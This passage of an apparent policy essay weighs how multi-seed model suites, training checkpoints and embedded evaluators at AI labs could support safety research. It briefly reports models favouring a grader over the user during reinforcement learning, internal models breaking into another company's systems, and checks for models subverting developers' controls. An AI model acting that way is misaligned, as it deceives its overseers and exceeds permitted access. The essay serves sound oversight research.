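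The researchers compared each model with 75 known runs, and the run it came from was always among them. In practice a model may come from none of the known runs, so the test would also need a minimum similarity to count as a match. Multi-seed suites help set this threshold because they show how similar two separate runs of the same recipe can be. With 20 answers per prompt, as in the study, checking a model takes 1,000 queries.

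The test would probably fail in some of the cases that matter most for misuse. Chang and colleagues tried it only on models with the same kind of post-training, and different fine-tuning could change the refusal pattern. Someone who wants a model for criminal purposes is likely to remove its refusals, and a model that never refuses has no refusal pattern. The data-order test from Kuditipudi and colleagues doesn't depend on refusals and worked on most of the fine-tuned models they tried, but it requires the developer's record of the training data order and the probabilities that the suspect model gives to training text. Many commercial products don't provide those probabilities.

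## Whether labs or funders should make such releases standard

Releasing a small suite carries little risk, so whether such releases become routine depends mainly on who pays for the runs and who documents them. A funder could pay for one shared suite, or AI labs could publish small models they already have. Labs could also keep their checkpoints private and let selected outsiders study them. Without a standard, each research team would train what it needs.

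### Who has paid so far

Much of this work has relied on donated computing time. Van der Wal and colleagues acknowledge that Stability AI, the company behind the image generator Stable Diffusion, donated the computing time for PolyPythias, while the Dutch Research Council and the European Research Council supported two of the researchers.

*Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* used compute from CoreWeave, which rents out AI chips, and funding from Coefficient Giving, a philanthropic funder formerly called Open Philanthropy. Its two lead researchers, one independent and one at the University of Cincinnati, did the study through a summer program at EleutherAI. Researchers like these benefit most from a public suite, because they are unlikely to get the compute to pretrain dozens of models or an invitation to work inside a lab.

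Public programs could pay for suites more regularly. The US National Science Foundation started a pilot of the National AI Research Resource in January 2024 to give researchers computing time, data and models. In August 2025 the foundation and Nvidia announced $152 million for Ai2 to build open models for science. The UK AI Security Institute opened a fund for alignment research the same year, with grants of up to £1 million. One grant of that size would cover ten 7B runs, which would cost roughly $240,000 in total, and leave money for staff.

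### A shared suite from a funder

Pretraining takes most of the compute in these studies, and any number of teams can use the same weights. Suppose a general-purpose suite costs $250,000 and a typical team would otherwise spend $25,000 on ten 1B runs for its own question. The shared suite is cheaper overall once more than ten teams use it instead of training their own. At least nine later studies have used PolyPythias, on topics from attention heads to subliminal learning, and most of those teams would probably not have trained the models themselves.

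A funder could also design the suite for safety research, unlike the makers of the existing suites. For example, it could insert test passages at random, as Hubble did, and include versions trained to refuse.

The main weakness is that every study using a suite inherits its design choices and any labeling errors. Trott points out that the available models are not a representative sample of possible models, because developers made most of them for particular research or commercial purposes. A popular suite could make this worse by concentrating research on one training recipe. Strong evidence about Pythia from fifty papers would be much weaker evidence about a model with different data and a different architecture.

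### Publishing the small models that labs already train

Magnusson and colleagues wrote when they released DataDecide that the small models labs train privately could be "rich sources of insight" if made public. The labs have already paid for the training, so releasing the models would add only storage and staff costs.

*A tour of data, eval, and scaling language models with Olmo* (Heineman, 2026) describes how Ai2 chose the data for Olmo 3. Ai2 trained a "swarm" of 30M-parameter models, each on a random mixture of text. For each benchmark, it then fitted a formula that predicts a model's score from its mixture, and it used these formulas to find the best mixture. The number of models needed grows in proportion to the number of data categories.

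A swarm isn't a multi-seed suite, because the recipe changes from model to model. Each score is

score = f(mixture) + run effect + measurement noise

where f is the true effect of the mixture. After fitting a formula for f, a researcher can measure how far the real scores are from the predicted ones. But that spread includes any error in the formula as well as the run effect, so it gives only a rough upper limit on seed variance.

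A lab could solve this by training a few of the mixtures twice with different seeds. If dⱼ is the difference between the two scores for mixture j, then with k repeated mixtures

s² = (d₁² + d₂² + … + dₖ²) / 2k

estimates the variance between runs, including measurement noise. The effect of the mixture drops out because both models in a pair have the same one. Ten pairs would give about as precise an estimate as ten runs of one recipe, if scores vary equally for every mixture. For a lab that trains 200 small models, ten extra runs would add 5 percent to the compute.

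The main weakness is that a 30M-parameter model is too small for most safety tests. The smallest models in the 2026 jailbreak study had 150M parameters. Commercial labs may also refuse to reveal their data mixtures, which would make the weights much less useful.

A lab could instead publish only s for each benchmark and safety test, which would reveal very little about its recipe. Outsiders couldn't check the figures, but they would know how much variation to expect when comparing two models. This is probably the easiest thing to ask of a commercial lab.

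### Private checkpoints for outside evaluators

Outsiders can study the most capable models only through private access. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each gave METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, access to their most capable internal models, including the models' raw reasoning, for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*.

Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that testing only the final checkpoint misses problems that arise earlier in development. Apollo, which studies whether models secretly work against their developers, has some evidence for this from its earlier work with OpenAI. As reinforcement learning progressed, models could increasingly favor the grader's preferences over the user's request. Outside researchers could not have studied this with the public suites.

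In the fall of 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI both announced programs for embedded evaluators, outsiders who work inside a company with access similar to an employee's. According to Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), the company can't publish everything relevant to safety because some of it, such as training information, is commercially sensitive, so it has started giving a METR team this kind of access. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) says such access lets evaluators "watch models take shape in training".

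OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (November 2026) names four assessors: Apollo, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six who will spend four months assessing the alignment of models throughout training, evaluation and internal use. They will examine, among other things, whether training rewards models for subverting their developers' controls. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a narrower six-week project to review OpenAI's own alignment tests for post-training.

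Apollo's project seems likely to involve checkpoints from training, because it would be hard to assess alignment throughout training without them. But the project has "scoped rules of access", and a general promise of employee-like access doesn't settle which checkpoints an evaluator may use. Anthropic acknowledges that there are no standards yet for what information embedded evaluators should have. Even full access would provide a multi-seed suite only if the company had repeated the training run with different seeds and kept the checkpoints.

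Making multi-seed releases standard may not matter for auditing one deployed model, since repeat seeds add nothing there. A few checkpoints from the model's own training would help much more, especially from before and after reinforcement learning. Companies could agree in advance to keep the weights from the beginning and end of each training stage for a fixed period.

The main weakness is that other researchers can't check or reuse the evidence. For METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it could help other developers. METR could still publish its main conclusions and disclose that the redactions affected the support for them. That is better than publishing nothing, but nobody else can reanalyze the data for mistakes.

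The company also controls what evaluators can see. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that OpenAI's pilot appears much more restrictive than the "employee level" access its chief executive had promised. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) describes an earlier case in which METR and Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI investigating how internal models had broken into another company's systems. The two groups could not query the model involved.

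Funding is another problem. *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Anthropic will pay Accenture for its evaluation, although Anthropic says pooled or government funding would be better.

Charnock and colleagues recommend giving evaluators the same access as employees who do similar work, limiting redactions to narrowly defined sensitive information, and publishing detailed reports at least quarterly. They also want evaluators to check for deception and similar behavior over a model's entire lifecycle, which would be a good reason to include training checkpoints explicitly. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) warns that the programs may not achieve much if evaluators lack access or resources, or if their findings have little influence on the company's decisions.

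### Leaving researchers to train their own models

A team that trains its own models can design them for its research question. Zhao and colleagues needed 200 seeds at each size to show that some abilities appear in only some runs, and no general suite is likely to include that many. Souly and colleagues trained 72 models to study poisoning because each configuration needed different planted text.

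For ordinary benchmarks, researchers may not need repeat runs. Heineman reports a test on ten 1B models that differed in seed and data order. Benchmark scores that varied more between seeds also tended to vary more between checkpoints. This supports using the checkpoints of one run to identify noisy benchmarks, as *Signal and Noise* proposed, though the pattern may not hold for jailbreaks.

Better tools could also reduce the need for a suite. Trott considers the objection that automated interpretability could quickly analyze each new model, so nobody would need to know whether a finding carries over from another one, and replies that researchers would still need a theory of what makes two models similar. That is a good answer for scientists who want general explanations, but it's less persuasive for a company that only wants to know whether the model it is about to deploy is safe.

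The main weakness of having no standard is that most safety studies with larger models would keep relying on single training runs. Researchers without much compute can't repeat the training themselves, and those with enough often prefer to use it for something new.

### What laws and definitions of openness require

Charnock and colleagues cite several rules on outside testing and risk reporting:

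- The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI requires companies that sign it to have qualified independent evaluators test their models.
- Illinois's SB 315 requires large developers to describe how they use third parties to assess catastrophic risks, and to hire an independent auditor every year.
- California's SB 53 requires developers to send the state summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use, every three months or on another reasonable schedule.

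A developer could train a model once, publish no checkpoints, and still comply with all of these provisions. The provisions mainly concern the risks of a particular company's models, and repeat seeds matter least for assessing those risks. Evidence about training methods is more like basic research, and a funding program suits it better than a legal duty.

Some definitions of openness already mention checkpoints. Heineman lists intermediate checkpoints among the requirements for what Ai2 calls a "fully open" model, along with the final weights, data, code, recipes and documentation. The Open Source Initiative's 2024 definition of open-source AI gives checkpoints from key stages of training, and the final optimizer state, as examples of what a release might include. Ai2's list does not include repeat seeds, so a single run can qualify as fully open. Such definitions could include a report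 of how many runs the developer trained and how much the scores varied, which would not require any extra runs.

### Coordination between institutions

Trott discusses the objection that seeds and checkpoints are missing for most models, which makes it hard to study whether findings generalize. Trott agrees this is a serious obstacle and expects that removing it "will likely require large-scale coordination between institutions in multiple sectors".

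PolyPythias shows how a small version of this can work. A company provided the compute, a nonprofit supplied the recipe and software, and researchers, mostly from universities, analyzed the results. The project lacked an independent group to check the runs before release. For a new suite, a commercial lab could also contribute one of its older recipes, which would make the results more relevant to its products without exposing its current methods.

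Institutions could also coordinate by dividing the work. Trott notes that studying when attention heads form requires checkpoints from throughout training, but studying where they form does not. One institution could therefore save hundreds of checkpoints from a few runs, while another could train many more seeds and publish only a few checkpoints from each.

### A minimum specification

The following would be a reasonable starting point for a funder in 2026:

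| Item | Minimum | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Number of runs | 16 at about 1B parameters and three at about 7B | The small models measure seed variance; the larger ones test whether the main results persist |
| Seeds | Four initializations, each with four data orders, at 1B | This separates the two sources of variation |
| Checkpoints | A dense series for four of the 1B runs, and about 20 checkpoints for every other run | Some changes are early and fast, but most comparisons of seeds need only a few checkpoints |
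| Optimizer states | Ten points in each of the four dense runs | Researchers can resume training and change one thing |
| Post-trained versions | Two per run, with public data and exact code | Base models don't refuse requests, and repeating post-training measures its own variation |
| Verification | Checks by an outside team before release | Mislabeled runs can mislead every later study |

At 2026 rental prices, the training would cost roughly $120,000, not counting staff, failed attempts or storage.

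Sixteen runs give an 81 percent chance of seeing at least one case of a failure that affects one run in ten, compared with 65 percent for ten runs. These figures assume that failures are independent. If a bad initialization causes the failure, the grid of seeds has only four chances to include one.

The grid makes up for this by separating initialization from data order much more efficiently. PolyPythias also has 16 runs at 160M, but even without the labeling errors, each set of three extra runs plus the original run would have formed only six pairs. A four-by-four grid gives 24 pairs that share only an initialization, 24 that share only a data order, and 72 that share neither.

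The grid can give a less precise average for the recipe. Write I² for the variance due to initialization, D² for the variance due to data order, and E² for everything else, including hardware effects. Then the squared standard error of the average is

I²/4 + D²/4 + E²/16

whereas with 16 entirely separate seeds it would be (I² + D² + E²)/16. If I and D are small, the two designs are almost equally precise. The jailbreak study found no clear effect of either factor at 1B, though it could have missed a modest one. The grid therefore seems worth the risk.

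For the dense series, a developer could save every step up to step 10, then save again each time the step number has grown by 10 percent, with no gap longer than 1,000 steps. The number of checkpoints needed to get from step a to step b at 10 percent growth is

ln(b/a) / ln(1.1)

or about 72 from step 10 to step 10,000. A run as long as Pythia's would have about 215 checkpoints, compared with Pythia's 154. Seven of them would be between steps 512 and 1,000, where Pythia has none and where several early changes seem to begin. The limit of 1,000 steps keeps the later part of the series useful for memorization studies.

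The four dense runs should each have a different initialization and a different data order, so that they are as independent as the grid allows. The 20 checkpoints from each of the remaining runs should include steps 0 and 1, for checking the seeds, and the halfway point, for memorization studies.

Verification should cover all runs, including failed ones. The outside team should check that each initialization and data order matches its label, record checksums, and reproduce a few published scores from the downloaded files. A funder could hold back part of the payment until the team has finished these checks.

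### Where a fixed standard could go wrong

A required number of seeds is the part of a standard most likely to waste money, because the number needed depends on what is being measured. One run can be enough to compare recipes on a stable benchmark, while detecting a 3-point difference in jailbreak rates takes about 21 runs of each recipe. If a standard required ten runs for every open release, Ai2 would have to spend tens of millions of dollars more on a model like Olmo 3 32B, or stop calling it open. The requirement should therefore apply only to dedicated research suites.

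If a rule set the number of seeds but not the model size, a developer could satisfy it with 25 tiny models that can't follow instructions. The sizes in the table will become outdated as training gets cheaper and researchers study more advanced abilities, so a funder should review them before each new suite.

Training methods also change. The 2023 Pythia models had one training stage. Heineman's slides show six for Olmo 3: pretraining, a short stage on higher-quality text, training on long documents, fine-tuning on worked examples, preference training and reinforcement learning. A checkpoint schedule based on Pythia would have missed the last five. A better rule is to save the weights at the beginning and end of every stage, with extra checkpoints wherever behavior changes quickly.

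A release standard can also become outdated as optimizers and safety training change. It should require whatever records the training code needs to resume a run, because a list of records written for Adam may not suit the optimizer that replaces it. The post-trained models will probably become outdated fastest, since developers keep changing how they train models to refuse requests. But post-training takes little compute, so a funder can pay to repeat it on the same base models with newer methods.

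A funder could start with only the four dense runs out of the 16 small ones, give the resulting models safety training, and measure how much they differ. Four runs give only a crude estimate of the standard deviation of a single score, but they would show whether the models fail on different prompts. If the four models behave almost identically on the safety tests that matter to the funder, it could spend the rest of the money on larger models or a second recipe.
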